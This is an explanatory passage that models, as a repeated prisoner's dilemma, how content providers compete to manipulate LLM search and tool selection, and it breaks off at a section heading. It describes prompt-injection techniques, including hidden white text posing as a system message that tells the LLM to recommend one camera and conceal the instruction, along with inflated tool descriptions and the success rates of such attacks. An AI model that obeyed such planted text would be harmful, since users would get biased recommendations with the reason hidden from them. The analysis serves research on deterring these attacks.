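# Whether repeated interaction and reputation can stop third-party content providers from manipulating an LLM's choices

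## How LLMs choose among outside providers, and why the choice can be a prisoner's dilemma

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act as intermediaries between people and businesses. When a user asks which camera to buy, an LLM search engine fetches web pages, many of them written by people with something to sell, and recommends a product or two. When a user asks about flights, an assistant picks one of several flight-lookup tools that outside companies have built. In both cases, outside parties, called providers, compete to be chosen, and each supplies a text about its offer, called a listing. The company that runs the search engine, assistant or tool store, called the platform, sets the terms of that competition.

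Providers can compete by offering something better or by writing text that manipulates the LLM into choosing them. If only one provider manipulates the LLM, it gains at its rivals' expense, but if all of them do, the recommendations get worse and every provider may end up with less than before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and two known remedies are repeated interaction between the same parties and reputation. Whether either remedy works here depends a good deal on how the LLM selects providers.

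### From listing to selection

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, describe how an LLM search engine handles a request. The LLM turns the user's request into a query and sends it to a conventional search engine. The search engine returns the top results, as whole pages or short snippets, which are added to the LLM's context, the text from which it generates its answer. The LLM then writes a reply that recommends some of the results. The context therefore contains both the user's request and the providers' text, and the LLMs of 2024 could not reliably tell instructions from data.

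Google Search's generative features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, work the same way. In a May guide for website owners, Google (2026) explains that its model sends out several related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might cover herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. Google also states that the ordinary ranking systems retrieve the pages from the ordinary search index, and that a page not eligible for ordinary results cannot appear in the generated answer. A web page therefore has to rank well enough to be retrieved, and the LLM then has to choose it from the retrieved pages.

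Tools reach the LLM more directly. A tool is a function that the LLM can call, for instance to look up the weather. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the common standards, the LLM sees only a tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. Anthropic's software adds these definitions to the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message (Anthropic, *Define tools*). Claude then decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description (Anthropic, *Tool use with Claude*). When the catalogue is large, a search comes first. Anthropic's search feature accepts up to 10,000 tools held back from the context, matches the query against their names, descriptions and inputs, and by default loads no more than five (Anthropic, *Tool search tool*).

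None of these fields holds a track record. A description may include the claim that 100,000 people trust the tool, but the provider wrote it. The LLM has little else to go on, as a check that Faghih and colleagues ran before their main experiment shows. They offered GPT-4.1 two functionally identical tools with the same description, and it used the one listed first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

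### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is text meant to win selection by misdirecting the LLM, through hidden instructions or false claims. For example, a weather tool's listing is accurate if it says "Returns the current temperature for a given city" and the tool does that. An exaggerated listing adds that this is "the most effective function for this purpose". Faghih and colleagues added that claim, along with advice to call the function whenever possible, to the description of one of two otherwise identical tools. The claim was false because both tools did the same thing, but the edited tool was used over seven times as much as the other.

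To test hidden instructions, Nestaas and colleagues built a web page for a fictional camera, the PixelBlitz Lightweight Pro. Human visitors saw one line of mild praise. The page also contained white text in font size 1, written to look like a system message, with instructions for the LLM to recommend only this camera and not to mention the message. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

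It is disputed where manipulation ends and ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO), or making pages rank well, begins. LLMs tend to favour text that closely matches the user's request, so a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" has an advantage when a user asks for exactly that. Nestaas and colleagues doubt that this is clearly malicious. Matching likely queries is considered good practice in traditional SEO, and a platform that wanted to penalise the claim would have to find out whether it is true. Even the camera page they use as an example without any injection is highly promotional.

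The platforms' rules are clear about obvious manipulation and ordinary optimization, but not about the cases in between. Google treats white text on a white background as spam, along with any attempt to manipulate its generative answers. It approves of ordinary SEO, but a site that produces a separate page for every variant of a query breaks the rules if it does so primarily to manipulate rankings or answers, so the verdict depends on intent. OpenAI tells developers to treat a tool's name and description "like product copy" and to keep testing and revising them (OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*). It also forbids them to steer the model's choice between plugins, make unverifiable claims, or give a tool a name such as "best" or "pick_me" (OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*). A developer who takes the advice on testing and revising far enough will drift towards breaking these rules.

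Companies that rank themselves fall in the middle. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that a firm could get AI Overviews to repeat the claim that it was the best in its category by publishing an article saying so on its own website. Nothing in such an article is hidden, and the firm may believe it. Anyone who punishes doubtful cases like this to deter manipulation will therefore punish some honest providers too.

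### One round of the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and incriminate the other.

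Two camera sellers, A and B, now take the prisoners' place. Each writes its page without knowing what the other will write. A seller cooperates by not manipulating the LLM and defects by manipulating it. The payoffs are illustrative units of profit, with A's listed first.

| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A manipulates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A earns R = 3 by refraining as well and T = 5 by manipulating. If B manipulates, A earns S = 0 by refraining and Q = 1 by manipulating (most textbooks write P for this last payoff). Either way, A earns more by manipulating, and the same holds for B. Both therefore manipulate and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had refrained.

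The argument depends only on the order T > R > Q > S. Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. That holds here, since R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the two sellers could not do better by taking turns manipulating.

Real providers may not face payoffs in this order, because R > Q is doubtful. If an LLM always recommended exactly one of the two cameras, and manipulation cost nothing, two manipulators would split the same sales as two honest sellers. Their customers might suffer, but the sellers would lose nothing by both manipulating, so they would face no dilemma. When manipulation costs nothing, R exceeds Q only if mutual manipulation reduces the sellers' combined sales. This can happen if the LLM makes fewer recommendations. Nestaas and colleagues found that products in Bing and Perplexity lost recommendations overall as more of them attacked, partly because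 Claude 3 Opus often recommended nothing when faced with several attacks at once. Combined sales would also fall, more slowly, if users stopped trusting the answers.

### What repetition changes

In a single round, A earns 2 extra units by manipulating while B refrains, and nothing offsets that gain. If the two meet again, B can base its next move on A's last one. If B responds to manipulation by manipulating in every later round, A gains 2 units in the current round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3).

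Those later losses are weighted by the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much a provider values the next round, including the chance that the round takes place at all. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 2 in the next round counts as 1.8 today, the same loss a round later counts as 1.62, and the endless series adds up to 18. That is more than the 2 units A gains by manipulating, so A does better not to manipulate. With δ = 0.1, the series adds up to only about 0.22, and A should take the 2 units.

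Impatience and doubt about the future lower δ in the same way. A seller who values next month's income at 99% of this month's, but thinks its listing has only a 50% chance of surviving the month, has a δ of about 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noted this equivalence in his comments on Flood's draft. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. Biologists also took up the idea. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a model and a computer tournament to argue that reciprocity can get started in an uncooperative population and, once established, resist invasion by other strategies.

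All of this assumes that the same parties keep meeting and remember what happened. When they do not, a party can rely on a provider's reputation, which is what the party expects of the provider based on how it has treated others. Reputation requires a stored record of past conduct that can be used in later selections.

### When thousands of selections amount to one round

An LLM may select a popular listing thousands of times a day, but the provider makes a decision only when it writes or changes the text. It therefore makes sense to count one round of the game as the time from that decision until someone can first penalize the provider for it, however many selections occur in between.

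δ depends heavily on the length of a round, which is the time others take to react to manipulation. Suppose a provider is perfectly patient, but its listing has a 1% chance each day of becoming worthless for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Then δ is 0.99 if others react within a day, 0.74 if they take 30 days, and below 0.03 if they take a year, at which point the provider is effectively playing only once.

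The question, then, is whether manipulation in one round lowers a provider's chances of selection in later rounds. Any one of three circumstances is enough to prevent that effect, even for a listing in constant use.

The manipulation may go undetected. A hidden instruction can tell the LLM not to mention it, and users often cannot see why the LLM picked a particular tool. The manipulative text need not be on the offender's own page. Nestaas and colleagues planted instructions on one site that promoted another, and in 80% of the successful attempts the answer did not mention the page with the instructions, so the beneficiary could deny responsibility. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites a Cornell Tech paper in which a single planted comment could change an AI's recommendation. In cases like these, a platform may find the text and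 still not know who is responsible.

The LLM may also start each session without a record of providers' past behavior. Anthropic's tool search, for example, searches the tool definitions anew on every call, and Anthropic stores nothing after the response. But a platform can keep a record outside the LLM and use it to decide which listings the LLM sees. Google's generative answers depend on its core ranking and spam systems, so a penalty there carries over. Plugins with high user satisfaction can get better placement in OpenAI's directory and be suggested proactively. The LLM's lack of memory makes the game one-shot only where no platform uses such a record, as when a developer gives an assistant a list of tools directly.

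Finally, the provider may be able to return under a new name after getting a bad record under the old one, which is called re-entry. Names are a weak form of identity in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to LLMs. According to its specification, a server's name is not guaranteed to be unique, and software should not rely on it to tell servers apart (Model Context Protocol). Tool stores can require stronger proof of identity, as OpenAI does by accepting plugins only from verified individuals or organisations. This makes re-entry harder, but how much harder depends on how easily one person can obtain a second verified identity.

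### Rivals and platforms as punishers

In the two-seller game, the rival does the punishing, and it can punish only by manipulating in return. This is a poor punishment because it hurts the honest seller as well as the offender. Both sellers' payoffs drop from 3 to 1 for as long as it lasts. In a market with many providers, it also hurts those who never manipulated anything. A rival can target the offender more precisely by planting text that calls the offender's site unsafe, but this gives users a false claim and breaks the platform's rules. The rival can also report the offender, as Google invites people to do, but then the platform does the punishing.

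The platform does not appear in the payoff table, but unlike the sellers, it can stop selecting an offender. Google may lower the ranking of sites that break its spam rules or remove them from its results (Google). OpenAI's *Plugin terms* let it remove any app at any time and for any reason, and Anthropic reviews the software in its directories on submission and afterwards. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025), which models ranking manipulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suggests a milder measure, which is for platforms to apply stricter scrutiny to providers with a history of manipulation.

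When a platform excludes a manipulative provider, honest providers are unharmed and the offender loses everything it earned through that platform. If a rival retaliated instead, the offender would still receive a payoff of 1. A platform can also compare a provider's conduct across many users and sessions, which a rival cannot. But the platform has to pay for detection and decide how to treat a firm that calls itself the best in its category and may sincerely believe it.

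## What the theory of repeated games requires for cooperation

In the camera sellers' game, A does better by not manipulating when δ is 0.9 and by manipulating when δ is 0.1, so the threshold, δ*, lies between the two. A few lines of algebra give its value, but they assume that the same two sellers meet forever and that each sees exactly what the other did. These conditions rarely hold for providers competing for an LLM's choice, so it matters how much of the theory still applies without them.

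### How patient a provider has to be

Suppose that B plays grim trigger, so it refrains until A manipulates and then manipulates for ever. If A always refrains, it earns R in every round. Discounted to today, that income is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A manipulates now, it earns T once and Q in every later round, which is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by refraining if

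R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δQ. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − Q) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − Q).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. S does not affect the threshold, because A never refrains while B manipulates. B's threat is also credible, because once both sellers expect manipulation forever, neither can gain by refraining alone.

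For a perfectly patient provider whose listing has a 1% chance each day of becoming worthless, the discount factor δ stays above 0.5 only if others react to manipulation within 68 days.

Cooperation requires more patience when punishments are milder. If B retaliates for three rounds and then forgives, the threshold rises to 0.54, and if B retaliates for only two rounds, it rises to 0.62. Under tit for tat it is 0.67, because A can manipulate once, accept one round at S = 0, and then return to cooperation.

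The number of sellers does not enter the formula. In his survey of the field, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) notes that large groups have no obvious disadvantage as long as everyone observes every action. He adds that this assumption is already strong for a small group and extreme for a large one.

### Many outcomes besides honesty

The folk theorem generalises this calculation. James Friedman showed in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. With more than two players, this also requires a technical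 condition. The extension adds nothing in the sellers' game, since A can always secure Q = 1 by manipulating. It matters where others can punish an offender more harshly than by competing with it, such as by shutting it out.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it. Manipulation in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the sellers are. Lopsided arrangements can also be equilibria. If A manipulates in every third round and B tolerates it, A averages 3.67 and B averages 2. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent conflict, so patient sellers could keep this up indefinitely. The theorem does not single out the honest outcome, and the sellers also have to settle on the same equilibrium. Wolitzky cites a name for this difficulty, the "missing choreographer" problem.

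The payoff table does not include users. The threat that keeps two sellers from manipulating an LLM could also keep them from cutting prices, or from mentioning a defect that all their cameras share. Economists have long used repeated games to explain cartels. If providers enforce cooperation, users may get honest listings, high prices, or both.

### A known last round

Cooperation also requires that the providers know of no final round. Suppose a tool store announces that it will close after a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, A manipulates because B has no later opportunity to punish it, and B manipulates for the same reason. Both can foresee this, so neither can encourage the other to refrain in the last round by refraining in the second-to-last, and both manipulate in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A provider that privately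 plans to abandon its listing also has a last round, whatever its rivals expect.

People in experiments nevertheless cooperate in games with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this by incomplete information, meaning that a player may be unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour.

Even a small chance that the other seller is stubborn can have a large effect. Suppose that the sellers are perfectly patient and will play 1,000 rounds, and that A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will play grim trigger regardless of its interests. If A manipulates with n rounds left, it can earn at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total. If A refrains until B manipulates, it earns 3n against a stubborn B and at least n − 1 against an ordinary one. Given the 5% and 95% chances of facing each type,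 A earns more on average by refraining whenever at least 50 rounds remain.

An ordinary B can work this out too. If it manipulated, it would reveal that it is not stubborn and cooperation would end at once, so it imitates a stubborn seller until the game is nearly over. Both sellers therefore refrain from manipulating for about 950 rounds, and manipulation can start only in the last 50 or so. Making the game longer does not lengthen this final stretch.

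However, the doubt must be of a kind that favors cooperation. Suspecting that B will manipulate regardless does not restore it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that varying the type of irrationality players suspect, while keeping its probability tiny, can support every outcome that the endless game allows. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation also becomes possible when the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge.

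### When partners change

Two providers, A and B, may appear together in an LLM's context only once. If A manipulates the LLM in that encounter, B has no chance to punish A later, so someone else has to do it.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) study players who meet at random and do not know whom they are facing. Cooperation can still survive through contagion. Every player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until the punishment reaches the original offender. The number of defecting players roughly doubles each round at first. Nearly two thirds of a population of 1,000 are defecting after ten rounds, and the same share of a population of one million after twenty.

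The weakness is that one mistake could end cooperation throughout the community. Ellison found ways to soften the punishment, for instance by occasionally restarting cooperation on a public signal, and showed that the result still holds with a little noise.

Contagion cannot sustain cooperation when a few players always defect. Wolitzky reports a result he obtained with Takuo Sugaya: if each player has some fixed chance, however small, of always defecting, average payoffs in a large anonymous population fall close to those of mutual defection, no matter how patient the other players are. When many players already defect, one more defecting makes almost no difference to later play, so ordinary players have no reason to cooperate. Recognising partners does not help much unless each pair meets often. An open web with even a few committed spammers resembles this case.

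Information about particular players restores cooperation. According to Wolitzky, partners who can gossip about others before they act can sustain cooperation under fairly mild conditions. Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities in which everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes by a fixed rule. Such a label is a record in the sense used here.

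### When conduct shows only through noisy outcomes

A camera seller may never see a rival's hidden instruction. It sees that its own sales fell, and sales also fall for innocent reasons.

Suppose that the two sellers observe only whether a month was good or bad for the market. A bad month has probability e if both refrain and a higher probability, d, if one of them manipulates. After a bad month, both manipulate for ever. A's gain of 2 from manipulating must now be no larger than δ(d − e), the discounted increase in the risk of punishment, times 2/(1 − δ(1 − e)), the value of cooperation over permanent conflict. The condition simplifies to

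δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2e).

If manipulation always causes a bad month and nothing else does, the threshold for δ is 0.5, as before. If d is 50% and e is 5%, the threshold rises to 0.71. If d is 10% and e is still 5%, no δ below 1 is high enough. Even where the condition holds, cooperation eventually ends by mistake, after 20 rounds on average when e is 5%.

Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in cartels whose members see only a fluctuating market price. In their model, the members respond to a low price by competing for a limited period and then colluding again. They have to do this even though nobody cheats, because members would be tempted to cheat if low prices were ignored. Honest providers who relied on each other's retaliation would likewise suffer from it occasionally.

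Players could do better if the evidence showed who had deviated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that a folk theorem holds under noisy public signals if the signals statistically reveal both that someone deviated and who it was. Players can then shift future rewards from the suspect to the others, whereas general retaliation makes everyone worse off. Even very weak signals suffice if the players are patient enough. Falling sales across a whole product category don't identify who deviated, and neither does an instruction that somebody planted on a third party's page.

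A shared signal works even less well in large groups. Wolitzky shows that when many players affect a single measure, such as a market price or the pollution of a lake, each has too little influence on it to fear the consequences. A rating system that keeps a separate signal for each player avoids this problem because the amount of information grows with the number of players.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces mistakes. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) has players run a statistical test as the game goes on, instead of reacting to each bad signal, and start punishing only when the test rejects the hypothesis that a player has been cooperating. A folk theorem follows if the test keeps both false accusations and missed offences under control. However, waiting delays punishment, which lengthens the round and so lowers δ.

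### A lasting seller and one-time buyers

In the games discussed so far, both sides have had something to lose. But a user who asks an assistant to find a camera may buy one only every ten years, while the seller deals with new customers daily. That user cannot threaten to punish the seller in later rounds, though later buyers can punish the seller by staying away.

Economists usually start from a model that Fudenberg and Levine published in 1989. A long-lived seller faces a sequence of buyers who each buy once and know the seller's past behavior. The buyers assign a small probability to the seller being committed to honesty. A self-interested seller can exploit that belief by behaving honestly.

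Suppose buyers initially see a 1% chance that the seller is committed to honesty, and each buys only if honest treatment seems at least 50% likely. Whenever a buyer holds back and the seller turns out to be honest, the next buyer has seen behavior that seemed less than 50% likely but was certain from a committed seller. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the seller is committed more than doubles. This can happen at most six times before the probability exceeds 50%, after which every buyer buys as long as the seller stays honest. For a patient seller, the value of a lasting reputation outweighs the six lost sales.

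The argument requires later buyers to learn how the seller behaved even when nobody bought. This is feasible for listings, since a platform can inspect a page that no LLM has recommended. The argument also requires buyers to know the seller's past behavior in detail. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) points out that the standard results assume that buyers see the seller's full history, or a long stretch of it in the exact order, whereas many real customers see only summary statistics.

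Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that a self-interested seller cannot keep up a false reputation for commitment forever when buyers see only imperfect signals of its conduct. Once buyers are nearly convinced, one bad outcome hardly changes their minds, which tempts the seller to cheat occasionally. This cheating makes bad outcomes more frequent, and in the long run buyers learn what kind of seller they are dealing with. The early benefits of a reputation can still be large, but a platform should not expect a provider to remain honest just because it has an excellent history.

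### A central record-keeper

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model how a record-keeper without police powers could enable medieval merchants to trust strangers whom no state would force to pay.

Each exchange in the model is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual honesty pays 1 and mutual cheating pays 0. On that scale, the camera sellers' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0 and −0.5. If every trader knows how its current partner behaved last time, traders can stay honest even if they never meet twice. A trader who cheats must stay honest in the next round while its new partner cheats it, after which everyone is honest again. With the sellers' payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 0.67, the same minimum as for tit for tat between two fixed sellers.

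At the other extreme, partners never meet again and know nothing about each other. A trader's conduct then has no effect on its future, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat every time. Into this second world Milgrom and colleagues introduce a "law merchant", who keeps records and settles disputes. Each round has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader may ask the law merchant whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. A query costs K. (The original paper writes Q for this fee.)
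2. The two trade, each honestly or dishonestly, and learn the outcome.
3. Either may appeal to the law merchant at a cost of C, but only if it made a query first.
4. If the trader who appeals was honest and its partner cheated, the law merchant awards damages of J.
5. The offender pays or refuses. Paying costs it f(J), which is at least J, since some value may be lost when assets change hands.
6. The law merchant enters any unpaid judgment permanently in the record.

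In the honest equilibrium, traders with clean records always make a query, and they trade honestly only if both have made a query and both have clean records. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. Since traders are not obliged to follow these rules, Milgrom and colleagues check each step, working backwards from the end of the round.

An offender pays damages because an unpaid judgment would leave it earning nothing in every later round, whereas a trader in good standing earns 1 − K each time. Paying is worthwhile as long as f(J) is no greater than δ(1 − K)/(1 − δ), the value of all future trade. A victim appeals if the damages, J, are at least the cost of appealing, C. Traders are honest if damages would wipe out the gain from cheating, T − 1. They pay for queries because a trader who skips one gets cheated and has no right of appeal. Checking a stranger's record protects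 the whole community, but traders would neglect it if the law merchant did not tie it to the right of appeal, which they want for themselves.

Together, the conditions require that

δ(1 − K)/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of T − 1 and f(C).

Damages have to be high enough to deter cheating and encourage complaints, yet low enough that offenders prefer to pay them. In one of the paper's examples, a query and an appeal each cost half the profit from an honest trade, and half of any assets transferred are lost. Cheating an honest partner pays twice as much as honesty, as it does for the camera sellers. The system then works if δ is at least 0.67. Free records and free appeals would bring the threshold back to 0.5. In a harsher example, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty and an appeal costs three times the profit from a trade, but a δ of 0.9 is still enough.

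All traders bear the cost of the queries in every round, so each earns 1 − K on average. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody pays for appeals or damages, and an institution like this can look like a pure expense when it is working.

The law merchant could also abuse its position, for instance by threatening to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which traders refuse, since anyone who pays once can expect the same demand forever. With the payoffs and query fee of the first example, this equilibrium raises the threshold to 0.75. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to deter offenders from bribing the law merchant to hide a real judgment. A platform that earns a commission on a manipulative provider's sales has a similar incentive to hide the manipulation.

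The Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, partly inspired the model of Milgrom and colleagues. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) conclude that economic history does not support the idea that private judges and similar arrangements successfully replaced public authorities. An article on Naked Capitalism (2015) states that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court operated there. The model's logic still holds, but the fairs do not prove that records can sustain honesty without coercive enforcement.

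Milgrom and colleagues say that merchants at the fairs, unlike traders in their model, did not have to make queries, because those who ran the fairs admitted only traders in good standing. An LLM tool store that screens listings in the same way does not have to persuade users to consult its record. Replacing users' complaints is harder. The model's traders always learn whether their partner cheated, and the law merchant always judges correctly, but a user misled by a hidden instruction may never find out. The traders also keep one name for life, so none can escape a judgment by returning under a new one.

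### How much a record has to contain

The law merchant's record distinguishes cheating an honest partner from refusing to deal with an offender. Simpler records can fail to sustain cooperation because they don't make this distinction.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models a large population in which each player's record is only the number of times it has defected. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit, and otherwise both defect. This rule can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l), where g = (T − R)/(R − Q) is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l = (Q − S)/(R − Q) is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The camera sellers fail this condition, because they have g = 1 and l = 0.5, which makes l/(1 + l) about 0.33.

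The original payoffs show why. To stop A from manipulating an honest rival, a mark on A's record must lower its future payoffs by at least 2. But A gets the same mark for retaliating against an offender, which gains it only 1 compared with refraining. A therefore spares the offender to avoid the mark, and offenders go unpunished. More generally, when g exceeds l, no record of only a player's own actions can support stable cooperation.

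*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) describes two solutions to this problem. The first is for a player's record to include what its partners did to it, as on Airbnb, where users can look up the feedback that a person left for others. This distinguishes retaliation from aggression and restores a folk theorem for long-lived players when there is little noise. The second is to use a punishment that no one would be tempted to inflict on an honest partner. Refusing to deal meets this condition, since a buyer gains nothing by walking away from a good seller. Retaliatory manipulation fails it, because players gain the most by manipulating honest partners. If the community punishes by exclusion, a record of each provider's own conduct can be enough, even with payoffs like the camera sellers'.

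Punishment rules must still tolerate some errors. If an honest provider has a 1% chance of wrongly receiving a bad mark in each round, a rule that expels providers after three bad marks will expel it after 300 rounds on average. Clark and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that under any fixed limit, almost everyone in a sufficiently long-lived population ends up with a bad record. But a very generous limit lets players with clean records defect freely until they approach it.

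Letting old offences lapse is a compromise, but it can fail if the record is too detailed. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see the exact dates of a borrower's defaults over a fixed number of past periods. A borrower whose only default is about to drop off the record will soon have a clean one, so lenders have no reason to refuse it now. That effectively shortens the record by one period, and the same argument then applies to the shorter record, until the record has no effect at all. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in those periods, because they can no longer pick out the borrowers whose punishment is nearly over.

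Records also fail if the people they describe can edit them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) models players who can erase any new signal about their conduct, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to remove bad reviews from Yelp. Because players can erase bad signals, their prospects never get worse. They cooperate only while a good signal would still improve their standing, and once they reach the top they defect from then on. If players live long enough, they defect almost all the time, whereas almost everywhere else in the theory a long future makes cooperation easier.

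## A repeated-game model of ranking manipulation in LLM search

Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University applied the theory of repeated games to LLM search engines in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, a paper first posted in January 2025 that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The payoffs T, R, Q and S in Hu's model depend on how often manipulation works, what it costs, and how much it harms the market when everyone does it, all of which researchers could in principle measure.

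### Payoffs when manipulation can fail

Two providers sell interchangeable products, such as equally good cameras, in a market worth 1 unit per round. In each round, each provider decides whether to attack, Hu's term for trying to manipulate the LLM's ranking. An attack succeeds with probability p and costs a fraction c of the market's value in one round. If both attacks succeed, the LLM's answers get worse, users trust them less, and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its former value.

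If neither provider attacks, each gets half of the market. A lone attacker takes the whole market if it succeeds and keeps its half if it fails. If both attack, they split a market worth only β if both succeed, one takes the whole market if only it succeeds, and they split the full market if both fail. Averaging over these outcomes gives the payoffs below. The example uses p = 0.9, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4.

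| Payoff | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T (attacks alone) | 1/2 + p/2 − c | 0.90 |
| R (neither attacks) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Q (both attack) | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.21 |
| S (refrains alone) | 1/2 − p/2 | 0.05 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than p/2 − (1 − β)p²/2, which is about 0.21 in the example. At a higher cost, a provider does better to tolerate a rival's manipulation than to manipulate too. The gap between R and Q is c + (1 − β)p²/2, so mutual manipulation hurts the providers only through the cost of the attacks and the damage to the market.

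### How patient the two providers must be

Under grim trigger, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − Q) as before, and with these payoffs it becomes

δ* = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²).

In the example, this threshold is 0.8/1.386, or about 0.58. A perfectly patient provider whose listing has a 1% chance each day of becoming worthless meets it if its rival reacts within 54 days.

Tit for tat again requires more patience. Its threshold is the gain from one attack divided by the loss in the round of retaliation, (T − R)/(R − S), which simplifies to 1 − 2c/p. In the example it is 0.89, and the rival has to react within 11 days. The threshold does not depend on β because the two providers never attack in the same round. A slightly less patient provider would attack, accept one round of retaliation, return to cooperating, and then attack again.

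The tit-for-tat threshold depends heavily on the cost of an attack, c, which is low for text. A successful attack takes half the market from the rival, and a successful retaliation takes half the market back. If attacks cost nothing, the provider gains now and loses the same amount later, which is attractive to anyone who prefers money sooner. The tit-for-tat threshold is 0.98 when c is 0.01 and approaches 1 as c approaches 0. The grim-trigger threshold only rises to 0.65, because permanent mutual manipulation would still destroy part of the market.

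How well grim trigger works therefore depends on β. If mutual success leaves 80% of the market intact, the threshold in the example is 0.75 instead of 0.58. If it leaves the whole market intact, the threshold is 0.89, the same as for tit for tat. Hu calibrates p and c but not β, so it is unclear how well grim trigger would deter manipulation in practice.

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker incurs the cost c in every round it attacks. But hidden text stays on a page once written, so a one-time cost may be more realistic. Hu shows that with a one-time cost, the grim-trigger threshold is (p − 2c)/(p − 2c + (1 − β)p²), or 0.62 in the example. A long conflict is less of a deterrent when continuing it adds no cost.

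### How cheap and reliable attacks are

Hu takes values for p from published experiments. Nestaas and colleagues found that direct attacks on search engines succeeded in roughly 95% to 100% of trials in some settings, while text planted on an outside page succeeded in at most about 25%. In tests of another attack, StealthRank, the promoted product's average position was between 1.46 and 2.50 on lists of eight or ten. Hu converts these positions into a p of 0.80 to 0.95 by dividing the product's distance from the bottom of the list by the distance from bottom to top.

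This conversion probably overstates p, which in the model is the chance of capturing the entire market. A product that always ranks second on a list of ten scores 0.89, although it may sell far less than the first. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that one attack by Nestaas and colleagues raised a fictional camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, a large gain that still left the camera unrecommended in about two out of five answers.

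For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) paid three companies $15, $50 and $450 to run LLMs. Hu estimates c by dividing these sums by a gross profit of $1,000 to $100,000 per round, which gives a range of 0.00015 to 0.45, and offers this range only as a rough guide. If c were 0.45, an attack with p = 0.9 would cost as much as it gains in the first round, so there would be no temptation to attack.

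However, these sums covered a whole study, in which Pfrommer and colleagues promoted 50 products on each LLM, so even $450 is only $9 per product. With a profit of $1,000 per round, c is at most 0.009, and the tit-for-tat threshold at p = 0.9 is at least 0.98. Labour and the risk of a penalty would add to the cost, but computing costs alone hardly deter anyone.

### Why a weaker attack can tempt more

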